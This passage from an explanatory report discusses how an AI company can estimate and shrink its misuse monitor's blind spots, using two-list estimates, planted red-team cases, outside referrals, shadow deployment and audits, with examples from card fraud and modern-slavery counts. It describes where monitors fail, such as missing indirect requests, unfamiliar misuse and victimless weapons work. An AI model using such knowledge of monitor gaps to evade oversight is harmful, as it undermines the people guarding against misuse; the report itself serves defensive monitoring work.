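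Bans have the opposite effect, as the last row shows. If the company bans a scammer on the first day, the scammer may never reach a victim who could complain. Tax and colleagues describe the same problem in online shopping, where automatic blocks hide labels that card issuers and other outsiders would have supplied. Losing these reports shrinks the overlap and makes the monitor look worse than it is. Because errors in opposite directions can offset each other, an estimate can be close to the truth by accident.

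### Counting victims of modern slavery and drug users

Researchers who study hidden populations usually combine more than two lists, a method called *multiple systems estimation*. The UK government used it to estimate that the country had between 10,000 and 13,000 victims of modern slavery in 2013. Silverman explains in *Multiple-systems analysis for the quantification of modern slavery* that he produced this estimate, which was part of the strategy leading to the Modern Slavery Act 2015. The data came from local authorities, police, charities, other organisations and the public. It covered 2,744 potential victims, but only 221 of them, about 8%, appeared on more than one list in the version that Binette and Steorts analysed.

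With several lists, analysts can allow for some connections between them, for instance if the police and local authorities tend to hear about the same people. But analysts always have to assume something about the people who appear on no list, and they cannot use the data to test that assumption.

The UK figure led to a long argument. Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues (2019) criticised it in *On the unreliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, and Vincent, Bales and colleagues (2020) replied in *Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation*. According to Binette and Steorts, the two sides disagreed about the assumptions, the robustness of the procedures and the accuracy of the results, much as statisticians had done over similar estimates in epidemiology twenty years earlier. Silverman himself later found that a small proportion of the possible models give rather different answers,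 and that other ways of choosing a model might pick one of those. In an example from Binette and Steorts, very slightly lowering a setting that controls which connections between lists the model includes widened the 95% range for the UK from about 10,000–15,000 to about 10,000–30,000.

Later referrals don't settle whether the old estimate was accurate. The Home Office's *Modern slavery National Referral Mechanism and Duty to Notify statistics* (2026) counts 23,411 potential victims referred in 2025 alone, well above the old estimate of the total. But the number of offences that qualify as modern slavery has grown considerably since 2015, as reviewers of the UK's methods note in Policing Insight. These reviewers still consider multiple systems estimation among the best methods available, along with sampling combined with carefully designed surveys.

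Binette and Steorts also tested the method against known answers. They treated everyone on one list as the whole population and estimated its size from the other lists. The local authorities' list, for example, had 94 people, 40 of whom also appeared on other lists, so the method had to estimate the total of 94 from the records of those 40. Across their usable tests, the best-performing procedure was about 14% too low in the median case, and its 95% ranges contained the right answer 90% of the time. The results are encouraging, but everyone in the tests was on at least one list, so the tests left out the people who are hardest to find.

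A company with separate lists of flags, reports from other platforms and reports from victims could try the same test, but it would need far more reports than the invented company has. If victims independently reported 5% of the 50 accounts, that would be two or three accounts, and the monitor would have flagged about one of them.

Jones and colleagues provide the strongest warning about links between lists. They used records of probation, drug treatment and arrests for possession, which covered 192,551 people in England who used heroin, other opiates or crack cocaine. Four models fitted the data perfectly, but their estimates of the total ranged from 288,000 to 927,000. The usual rule for choosing a model would have selected the highest estimate, which would mean that 2.7% of adults under 65 used these drugs, a share that experts considered infeasible.

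Some of the trouble probably comes from precapture, because the police and probation services refer drug users to treatment. Jones and colleagues also simulated two data sets with referrals between lists. The true total in each was 200,000, but the usual rule gave estimates of about 174,000 for one and 307,000 for the other. Jones and colleagues advise choosing lists with few connections and recording who referred each person and when, so that analysts can remove likely precaptures. A misuse team can similarly ask whoever sends a report how they found the activity and whether information from the company helped them.

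AI accounts raise a further difficulty because the simple formula assumes a fixed population. The operator in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 Claude accounts could count as one case or as 29, and a banned user who comes back adds another account. Silverman describes a similar problem in *Modern Slavery Research*. Reports of online child sexual exploitation often include the internet address of the device involved, but addresses drop out of use when someone detects or blocks them. He and Rowland Seymour are developing a version of multiple systems estimation that allows for this.

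Given this record, a misuse team should treat its two-list estimate as a rough check on other evidence. If the estimate is far above the number of confirmed cases, the monitor is probably missing a lot. If it is close to that number, the monitor may still be missing a lot, because outsiders may overlook the same misuse.

### Immediate and delayed labels in card fraud

Card companies have long used two sources of labels. Investigators call the cardholders behind the most suspicious payments and label those payments right away. Customers dispute other fraudulent payments later, when they read their statements. After a set period, such as a month, the company assumes any undisputed payment is genuine.

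In *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2017), Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues tested whether a company should combine investigators' labels and delayed labels in one training set. They used more than 75 million online card payments, about 0.2% of them fraudulent, and assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day and that the delayed labels arrived after a week. They first trained a single model on all the labels, then compared it with a version that trained a separate model on each kind of label and averaged the two scores. With separate models, a larger share of the cards sent to investigators had been used fraudulently.

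The investigators' labels were few but recent, and they covered payments similar to those in the next alerts. In a combined training set, the far more numerous delayed labels outweighed them. But a model trained only on the investigators' labels was by far the worst at ranking all payments from most to least suspicious. Its training data included few ordinary payments, so it was useful only among payments that already looked risky.

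Dal Pozzolo and colleagues also tried to correct the investigators' labels by weighting each payment according to its chance of being examined. This made the alerts less precise, because investigators were most likely to examine the riskiest payments, which therefore got the lowest weights. The same technique worked in a control experiment where the labelled payments were a random selection of those above €500. So when the aim is to fill a short list of alerts with real fraud, weighting can fail even if every labelled case has a known or estimated chance of selection.

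An AI company can also train separate models on the two sources, but it shouldn't average their scores. As Dal Pozzolo and colleagues point out, averaging in practice produces alerts only for payments that both models score as very likely to be fraud. Suppose a misuse team trains one model on flagged cases and another on reported ones. If an account with an unfamiliar kind of misuse gets 0.02 from the first and 0.90 from the second, its average is 0.46, which may fall below the cut-off. The team would then miss the account because of the first model's blind spot, even though the second model had recognised the activity. The team could instead act on the higher of the two scores, or reserve part of the investigators' time for each model's alerts. Either choice will probably produce more false alarms.

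The second model also needs examples of ordinary accounts. Card companies use undisputed payments, which are fairly safe to treat as genuine because cardholders have their own money at stake and a list of every transaction. Victims of an influence operation have no such list, so an AI company can't safely assume that unreported accounts are benign. Random reviews of unflagged accounts provide more reliable examples, but fewer of them.

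The study measured the precision of alerts, not whether separate training helps find kinds of fraud that earlier models missed, so its result is only indirect evidence about blind spots.

### Misuse that outsiders are unlikely to report

Misuse is more likely to be reported when it has visible victims. Based on the scammers' own messages, OpenAI thinks the Cambodian network may have interacted with hundreds of targets, any of whom could have complained. Someone who uses a model to plan a weapon alone has no victim until the weapon is used, and may never mention the plan to anyone else. A monitor could therefore have an excellent catch rate on reported scams and still miss most weapons work.

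Even victims rarely have a reason to contact an AI company. A person who receives a fraudulent message usually can't tell that a model wrote it, let alone which one. They may complain to the police or the platform that carried the message, and someone there then has to trace it to the AI company. If victims notice half of all cases, half of those reach an organisation with investigators, and the investigators trace a fifth of those to the right company, only 5% of cases end in a report.

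Most reports are likely to come from organisations with staff who look for misuse. The outside sources in the published cases include WhatsApp, Meta, OpenAI and a group of specialist researchers, all of which have such staff. Small forums and local charities seldom do. Misuse that spreads through them, or in languages that few investigators read, will probably be rare among reports even if it is common. A company can partly correct for this by giving those groups a way to report misuse and calculating catch rates separately for each source. If the monitor had flagged 80% of the accounts large platforms reported but only 20% of those charities reported, the combined rate would depend mainly on how many reports each group sent.

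Outsiders also make mistakes, and a business rival or political opponent may report an innocent user on purpose. Investigators should judge each report before it enters the test or the training data. The person reporting may not be allowed to share all the evidence, so some cases will stay unresolved, and the team should record them that way instead of clearing the users.

Reports also arrive late. If a company replaces its monitor every three months and a typical report concerns activity from five months ago, the report shows whether an earlier monitor caught that activity. Engineers can still run the current monitor on the old conversations if the company has kept them.

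### When the logs are gone before the report arrives

How long a report remains useful depends partly on how long the company keeps conversations. Companies delete them to protect users' privacy, and investigators may then be unable to confirm a report or see what the monitor missed.

Deleting records can also bias the catch rate, because a company has reason to keep evidence about banned accounts for longer. Suppose the invented company keeps records of every flagged account but deletes those of unflagged accounts after 90 days. Half of the 25 reports about unflagged accounts arrive after the records are deleted, so investigators can't match them to an account. The remaining reports cover 25 flagged accounts and about 12 unflagged ones. The catch rate appears to be 67% instead of 50%, and the two-list estimate falls from 1,000 to 750. The company can detect this problem by recording and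 counting the reports it can't match.

Keeping every conversation for years would solve the problem but greatly reduce users' privacy, and nearly all of those users have done nothing wrong. A less intrusive option is to delete the conversations on schedule but keep a short record for each account, with its registration details, the monitor's version and score, and the date of any flag. Investigators could then match a late report to an account and see whether the monitor had flagged it. They would have to rely on the outsider's evidence to judge whether the account had been used for misuse, and engineers could not train the monitor on the deleted conversations. Even a short record contains personal data, so the company would need to limit who can search it and for how long.

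If the conversations still exist when a report arrives, the company should preserve them immediately, before investigating the report. Otherwise it may delete them on its normal schedule before the next monitor is ready for testing.

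## Running a retraining round and checking whether blind spots shrink

In a retraining round, engineers have to test the monitor on the randomly reviewed, planted and referred cases before training it on them.

### One round, step by step

1. The team tags every confirmed case with its route of discovery, such as a flag, a referral or an exploratory review. Linked accounts take the tag of the first account in their chain. If the monitor flagged an account that an outsider also reported, it gets both tags, because the two-list estimate needs the overlap.
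2. Before any training, the team sets aside this round's randomly reviewed, planted and referred cases for testing. It keeps each network, and each red-team writer's work, on one side of the split. Cunningham and colleagues did this with writers when they tested probes on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work had never gone into training.
3. The team writes down which results would justify deploying the new monitor, and which data it will exclude.
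4. Engineers weight the training cases and limit how many come from one network. If 200 of the 480 familiar cases belong to a single operation, they might keep 20.
5. Engineers train the new monitor. Accounts that reviewers examined and cleared are the safest benign examples.
6. The old and new monitors score the same live traffic, while only the old one's flags have any effect.
7. The new monitor scores stored activity from earlier rounds.
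8. The team decides whether to deploy, records why, and releases this round's test cases for training in the next round.

Holding the test cases back means that a kind of misuse a reviewer discovers today won't reach the training data until the next round. For dangerous misuse, engineers can write a rule by hand in the meantime.

A team can easily use test data twice by accident. When Cunningham and colleagues combined a probe with a separate classifier, they chose the mixing weights that worked best on the test set. Equal weights did almost as well, so this probably made little difference. With only 20 referred cases, choosing weights this way could easily mislead a team.

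### Weighting a dozen explored cases

In the invented example, the monitor found 500 cases of misuse, and 20 of them (4%) are of the unfamiliar kind, but the true share is 40%. Suppose that in the previous round the team spent its 2,000 exploratory reviews on unflagged accounts that a second signal picked out. The team found 12 cases, nine unfamiliar and three familiar, and each represents about 25 accounts. The unfamiliar share of the weighted training data is then (20 + 9 × 25) / (500 + 12 × 25), or about 31%. This share is below 40% because 200 of the missed accounts were outside the group that the team reviewed.

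Those 12 cases now carry more than a third of the weight, so the result depends heavily on which accounts the reviewers happened to draw. The table shows the effect of capping the weights of those cases.

| Weight of each explored case | Unfamiliar share, on average | Range in 19 rounds out of 20 | Equally weighted cases with the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 (no cap) | 31% | 17–43% | 80 |
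| 10 | 18% | 10–26% | 226 |
| 5 | 12% | 7–17% | 392 |
| 1 | 6% | 5–7% | 512 |

The last column is the square of the summed weights, divided by the sum of the squared weights. Without a cap, the 512 cases are only about as informative as 80 equally weighted ones. A cap of 10 makes the share vary less, but its whole range is below the true 40%.

It is hard to predict which cap will produce the best monitor, so engineers can train several versions and compare them on cases reserved for that choice, which must be separate from the final test cases. If users' behaviour has changed little, pooling reviews from several rounds is better than capping. After four such rounds, the team would have about 48 explored cases with a weight of about six each, and the range would narrow to 24–37% without a cap.

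The number of benign examples also matters. Carcillo and colleagues varied how many unexamined card transactions they added to the training data as genuine. Precision was highest when they added 2% of each day's transactions. They suggest that adding too few leaves the selection bias in place, and adding too many makes fraud too rare in the training data.

### Running the old and new monitors side by side

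According to *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (2026), deployment usually starts with *shadow deployment*, in which a new model runs alongside the existing system without affecting it. Engineers may then move to *canary deployment*, in which the new model handles a growing share of traffic.

A shadow run can quickly expose false alarms that offline tests missed. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes an automated observer that checks a language-model agent for fabricated output. On the first day of its shadow run, one of its rules wrongly fired on a star-rating field that about ten sources legitimately repeated. The developers fixed the rule that day, and the observer then raised no alarms for 26 days. This is good evidence that the observer rarely raises false alarms, but not that it catches fabrications, since an observer that could detect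 nothing would also have raised no alarms.

In the invented example, engineers set the new monitor's cut-off so that it flags 2,000 accounts, as the old one does, because a monitor can always catch more misuse by flagging more accounts. Suppose the new monitor then catches 78% of familiar misuse and 30% of unfamiliar misuse. To learn which monitor catches more, investigators need to examine the accounts each one flags without knowing which monitor flagged them.

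| Flagged by | Familiar misuse | Unfamiliar misuse | All misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both monitors | 460 | 18 | 478 |
| Old monitor only | 20 | 2 | 22 |
| New monitor only | 8 | 102 | 110 |
| Neither | 112 | 278 | 390 |

The company can't see the last row, so it can't calculate either monitor's catch rate. It can still calculate the ratio between the two rates, because the unknown total cancels out. Coibion et al. (1994), in *Is there a role for cervicography in the detection of premalignant lesions*, calculated such a ratio by dividing the number of lesions that one test detected by the number that the other detected in the same women. In the invented example, the ratio is 588 / 500, so the new monitor catches about 18% more misuse. The company can't tell from this whether the catch rate rose from 50% to 59% or from 80% to 94%.

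*Screening for Cervical Cancer Precursors With p16/Ki-67 Dual-Stained Cytology* used three tests and assumed that almost no one who was negative on all three had the disease, which allowed it to report absolute catch rates. A misuse team shouldn't make this assumption, because monitors tend to miss the same indirect requests, and in the example both monitors miss 39% of misuse.

During a canary deployment, different monitors cover different users, and one group may contain more misuse by chance. *Comparing the sensitivities of two screening tests* describes a way to estimate the ratio of the two sensitivities when the amount of disease differs between two randomised groups. The method requires everyone who tests positive on one test to take the other as well, so each monitor would have to score the accounts that the other flagged.

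A shadow run may favour the old monitor. When the old monitor's flag leads to a ban, the account sends no more messages, including any that would have raised the new monitor's score. Engineers can partly allow for this by comparing both scores at the time of the first flag, but they can't find out how the new monitor would have scored the conversations that the ban prevented.

### Comparing monitors trained on different amounts of data

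A new monitor may look worse only because it had less training data. Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion*, using detectors of network attacks on three public data sets. The existing detector was trained on 2,000 examples each of attacks and normal traffic, and its replacements on 512 of each. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of attacks caught and the share of normal traffic not flagged.

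When the traffic had not changed, always deploying the replacement lowered balanced accuracy by 1.70, 0.65 and 0.24 points on the three data sets. With 2,000 examples of each class, the average loss essentially disappeared. A misuse team can have the same problem after it sets aside test cases and stops counting unexamined accounts as benign.

Most of the loss disappeared when each replacement trained on little data was first tested on 32 labelled examples and deployed only if it beat the existing detector. This check had no benefit on average when both detectors were trained on the same amount of data. In one setting it raised balanced accuracy but lowered the catch rate on attacks by about one point, so a team should look at catch rates separately. These experiments used constructed changes in traffic. In 13 replays of real traffic in its original order, deploying every replacement never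 did worse than keeping the old detector.

### Re-scoring stored activity

Running the new monitor on old accounts can reveal misuse that the company missed at the time. It also shows which known cases the new monitor would miss. In the example, those are the 22 accounts that only the old monitor flagged. Engineers should read them to see whether they have something in common.

The new monitor flags 478 of the 500 cases that the old one found, or 96%. It can't outperform the old monitor on those cases, because the old one scores 100% on them by definition. The bias is reversed for misuse found by reviewing unflagged accounts, where the old monitor scores zero by definition. A fair comparison has to weight and combine the two sets, or use planted cases and referrals that neither monitor helped select.

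### Deciding whether to deploy

The invented company might require in advance that the new monitor lose at most five percentage points on planted familiar cases and catch more unfamiliar misuse in both the planted cases and the referrals. The new monitor meets these requirements. It catches 78% of planted familiar cases, down from 80%, and 30% of planted unfamiliar ones, up from 5%. It also flags six of the 20 referred accounts involving unfamiliar misuse, up from one with the old monitor.

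The referrals alone are weak evidence. The monitors disagree on five of the 20 accounts, and the new one does better on all five. If the two were equally good, one of them would do better on all five about 6% of the time. The planted cases make chance a very unlikely explanation for the new monitor's better results, and the referrals make it less likely that it has only learned to recognise the red team's work.

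In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) tested a formal rule of this kind on a safety classifier. They simulated 100 episodes in which a new category of harmful content entered the traffic and set off an alarm. The system then updated a small probe that corrects the classifier's verdicts. It accepted the update if, on 300 separate labelled items, the catch rate had fallen by at most five points from its earlier level and the rate of wrongful blocks had risen by at most five points. An update passed in 79 episodes, using a median of 600 labels.

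The measured catch rates had a standard error of three to seven points, which is large relative to the five-point tolerance. If the standard error is five points, an update that actually lowers the catch rate by ten points will still pass about one time in six. The updates that passed had improved the catch rate in only 44 of the 79 episodes.

Sandoval and Topcu also ran five sequences of successive campaigns on the same system. Two sequences ended when a new campaign set off no alarm, so nobody collected labels and the harm went unmeasured. A company that retrains only after an alarm would create the same gap, so the reviews and tests should follow a fixed schedule.

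The company can deploy the new monitor alongside the old one. If investigators examined accounts flagged by either monitor, they would find 610 cases instead of 588, but they would also examine more innocent accounts. Even if the company stops acting on the old monitor's flags, running it in shadow shows which later cases it would have missed.

### Measures of whether the loop is breaking

The table shows what the company would measure on average under each monitor if the real misuse stayed the same.

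| Measure | Old monitor | New monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate on planted familiar cases | 80% | 78% |
| Catch rate on planted unfamiliar cases | 5% | 30% |
| Catch rate on referred accounts | 50% | 59% |
| Flagged misuse that the previous monitor would have missed | not known | 19% |
| Misuse per 1,000 random reviews of unflagged accounts | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Unfamiliar share of flagged misuse | 4% | 20% |

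Catch rates on cases from independent sources are the most direct evidence of whether blind spots have shrunk, but they also change when the sources do. Suppose the old monitor had flagged 25 of 50 referred accounts, and a large platform then sends 50 extra reports about familiar scams, 40 of them about accounts the monitor had already flagged. The catch rate on referrals would rise from 50% to 65% with no change in the monitor. Separate catch rates for each kind of misuse and each source would prevent this rise from being mistaken for an improvement.

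The share of confirmed misuse that the previous monitor would have missed shows whether retraining is adding anything. However, this share can also be high when the new monitor has swapped one blind spot for another. If the old and new monitors each caught 500 cases with no overlap, the share would be 100% but the catch rate would be unchanged. The team therefore also needs to know how many cases the old monitor caught that the new one misses. A share near zero may mean that the monitor has few blind spots left, or that it has settled at a stable point with blind spots remaining.

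The number of cases that random reviews find is much too noisy to track from round to round. The team would have to review about 900,000 accounts under each monitor to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall from 0.50 to 0.41 per thousand. In the group with the second signal, reviewers find about six cases per thousand. Even if a new monitor halved that rate, the team would need about 8,000 reviews before the change and 8,000 after it to have the same chance of detecting the drop. The number found can also fall because reviewers have become worse at recognising misuse.

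If confirmed cases are spread more widely across kinds of misuse after a retraining round, that suggests the monitor is catching things it used to miss. But the spread also widens if analysts split one category into several, and it can't include a kind that nobody has named. Counting techniques instead of accounts can also make the spread look wider than it is. The 832 banned accounts that Guru and colleagues studied covered 482 techniques, but 574 of the accounts had used Claude to develop malware or other attack capabilities, and fewer than 12 had used it for remote-access services.

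### When the number of confirmed cases falls

Confirmed cases may fall because there is less misuse or because the monitor catches a smaller share of it. Suppose confirmed familiar cases fall by a fifth while the cut-off and the number of investigators stay the same. If the monitor still catches 80% of planted familiar cases and outsiders' reports have also fallen by a fifth, there is probably less misuse. If the catch rate on planted cases has dropped to 64% and outsiders report as much as before, the monitor has probably got worse.

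Offenders may also have changed their methods while the planted cases still imitate the old ones. The catch rate on planted cases then stays at 80% even though the monitor is missing more real misuse. The main warning would be steady or rising reports from outside, but misuse without victims might not produce any reports.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose the company has 1,000 hours per round to find and test blind spots, enough for 2,000 half-hour reviews. Suppose also that investigating a referral takes two hours and writing a convincing planted account takes four.

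| Use of time | Hours | Result, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Investigating 50 referrals | 100 | 25 real cases that the monitor missed |
| Writing 100 planted cases | 400 | A catch rate for chosen kinds, but no real cases |
| 2,000 reviews in the group with the second signal | 1,000 | 12 real cases that the monitor missed |
| 2,000 random reviews of all unflagged accounts | 1,000 | One real case that the monitor missed |

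Referrals are by far the quickest way to find missed misuse, at four hours per case compared with 83 in the second-signal group, so the company should investigate all the credible ones first. It can't increase the number of referrals at will, but it can spend time helping charities and small platforms send reports.

Planted cases are the better choice when the team already knows what it wants to test, especially for rare misuse without victims, such as weapons work. Finding 100 real cases of the unfamiliar kind by reviewing the second-signal group would take about 11,000 hours. Exploration is worth the many hours it takes when the team suspects it is missing kinds it doesn't know about, for instance after referrals reveal a kind that no one had thought to plant.

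A reasonable starting split for this company would be 100 hours on referrals, 400 on planted cases and 500 on exploration, including some reviews outside the second-signal group. These proportions are based on invented figures, and a company should revise them once it has its own.

### A fraud framework that requires fresh evidence

Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proposes a formal rule for deciding when recent evidence is good enough to let a model act alone. A fraud team can approve a transaction automatically, send it to an analyst or block it automatically. It first sets a limit on errors, such as at most 2% fraud among automatic approvals. Analysts then audit a random share of transactions, including ones that the model would have approved. The team may automate approval for a range of scores only if

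upper bound on the audited error rate + (allowed change per period × average age of the audits) ≤ limit.

The upper bound allows for chance variation in the sample, and the second term allows for the possibility that fraud has become more common since the audits. Anything that fails the test stays with the analysts.

One sample record covers a day of online payments. The team had completed 6,643 audits, which were about 15 days old on average and had found 85 errors. The error rate was 1.28%, with an upper bound of 1.906%. With no allowance for change, the upper bound was below the 2% limit, and the system approved 2,777 transactions automatically. Analysts handled 798 of the day's 3,267 transactions, including 308 as audits of automatic approvals. The true labels later showed that 41 of the 2,777 automatic approvals (1.48%) were fraudulent.

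The approval in this record passed by a thin margin. It would have failed the test if the fraud rate could have risen by more than about 0.006 percentage points a day. Deng proves that past labels and current scores can't guarantee today's error rate unless the team assumes some limit on change. When Deng set that limit to zero in a simulation where the risk had really increased, the rule authorised unsafe automation up to 99.96% of the time. With the correct limit, it did so at most 4.06% of the time.

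Deng tested the framework on three sets of financial data with simulated audits. With no allowance for change, it automated 84.4%, 67.4% and 81.3% of decisions. An allowance per period of 2.5% of the error limit cut these figures to 5.4%, 5.4% and 59.5%. For a separate test on synthetic bank applications, Deng predicted that an allowance of 10% would send every decision back to analysts. The system still automated 99.2% of them, because the evidence was recent and well below the limit. A fixed allowance therefore does not reliably stop automation.

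The size of the audit budget also affected analysts' workload. In the online-payment data, auditing 5% of transactions left analysts with 27.0% of all cases. Auditing 10% reduced this to 23.2%, because better evidence allowed more automation, but auditing 30% raised it to 37.6%.

An AI company that leaves unflagged accounts alone is in effect approving them automatically. It could apply the same test, but misuse is so rare that the test would support only a modest claim. If 2,000 random reviews found one case, Deng's formula for a single test at 95% confidence would put the upper limit on the rate of missed misuse at about 0.29%, or nearly 2,900 accounts per million. If the reviews were four months old and the rate could have risen by 0.02 percentage points a month, the limit would be 0.37%. Reporting that limit is still more useful than reporting a 95% catch rate measured on confirmed cases,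 because the limit comes with the age of the evidence and the assumption behind it.

### What an outside auditor would need

Deng's record is a good model for what a company could show an auditor. It states the evidence, its age, the rule and the decision, so someone else can repeat the calculation. For a misuse monitor, an auditor would need:

- confirmed cases by kind and by route of discovery, counting both accounts and networks
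- the number of unflagged accounts reviewed, how the team chose them, which accounts it could not review, and what it found
- results on planted cases for each kind, with the dates and the writers' access to the monitor
- the number of referrals received, matched to an account and confirmed, and how many of those accounts the monitor had already flagged
- the rule for deployment, with proof that it predates the test, and the results for monitors that the company rejected

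A company could make its totals look better by choosing an easy sample or leaving out an embarrassing test, so the auditor should draw the random sample, plant some cases that the company hasn't seen, and check a few verdicts against the original conversations. Most of the audit can use counts and logs, which limits how many private conversations outsiders read.

AI companies publish only some of the data needed to check whether blind spots shrink. Cunningham and colleagues report a month-long shadow run on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, from December 2025 to January 2026, in which a probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier. They give refusal rates and red-team results for four systems, but no catch rate on real misuse. The final system refused 0.050% of traffic, compared with 0.036% for its predecessor, and red-teamers found serious weaknesses in it less often. Guru and colleagues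 show how banned accounts were spread over techniques, but not how many were found by automated safeguards and how many by investigators. From these two publications, an auditor could calculate only how confirmed cases were spread over kinds of misuse, and only for hacking.
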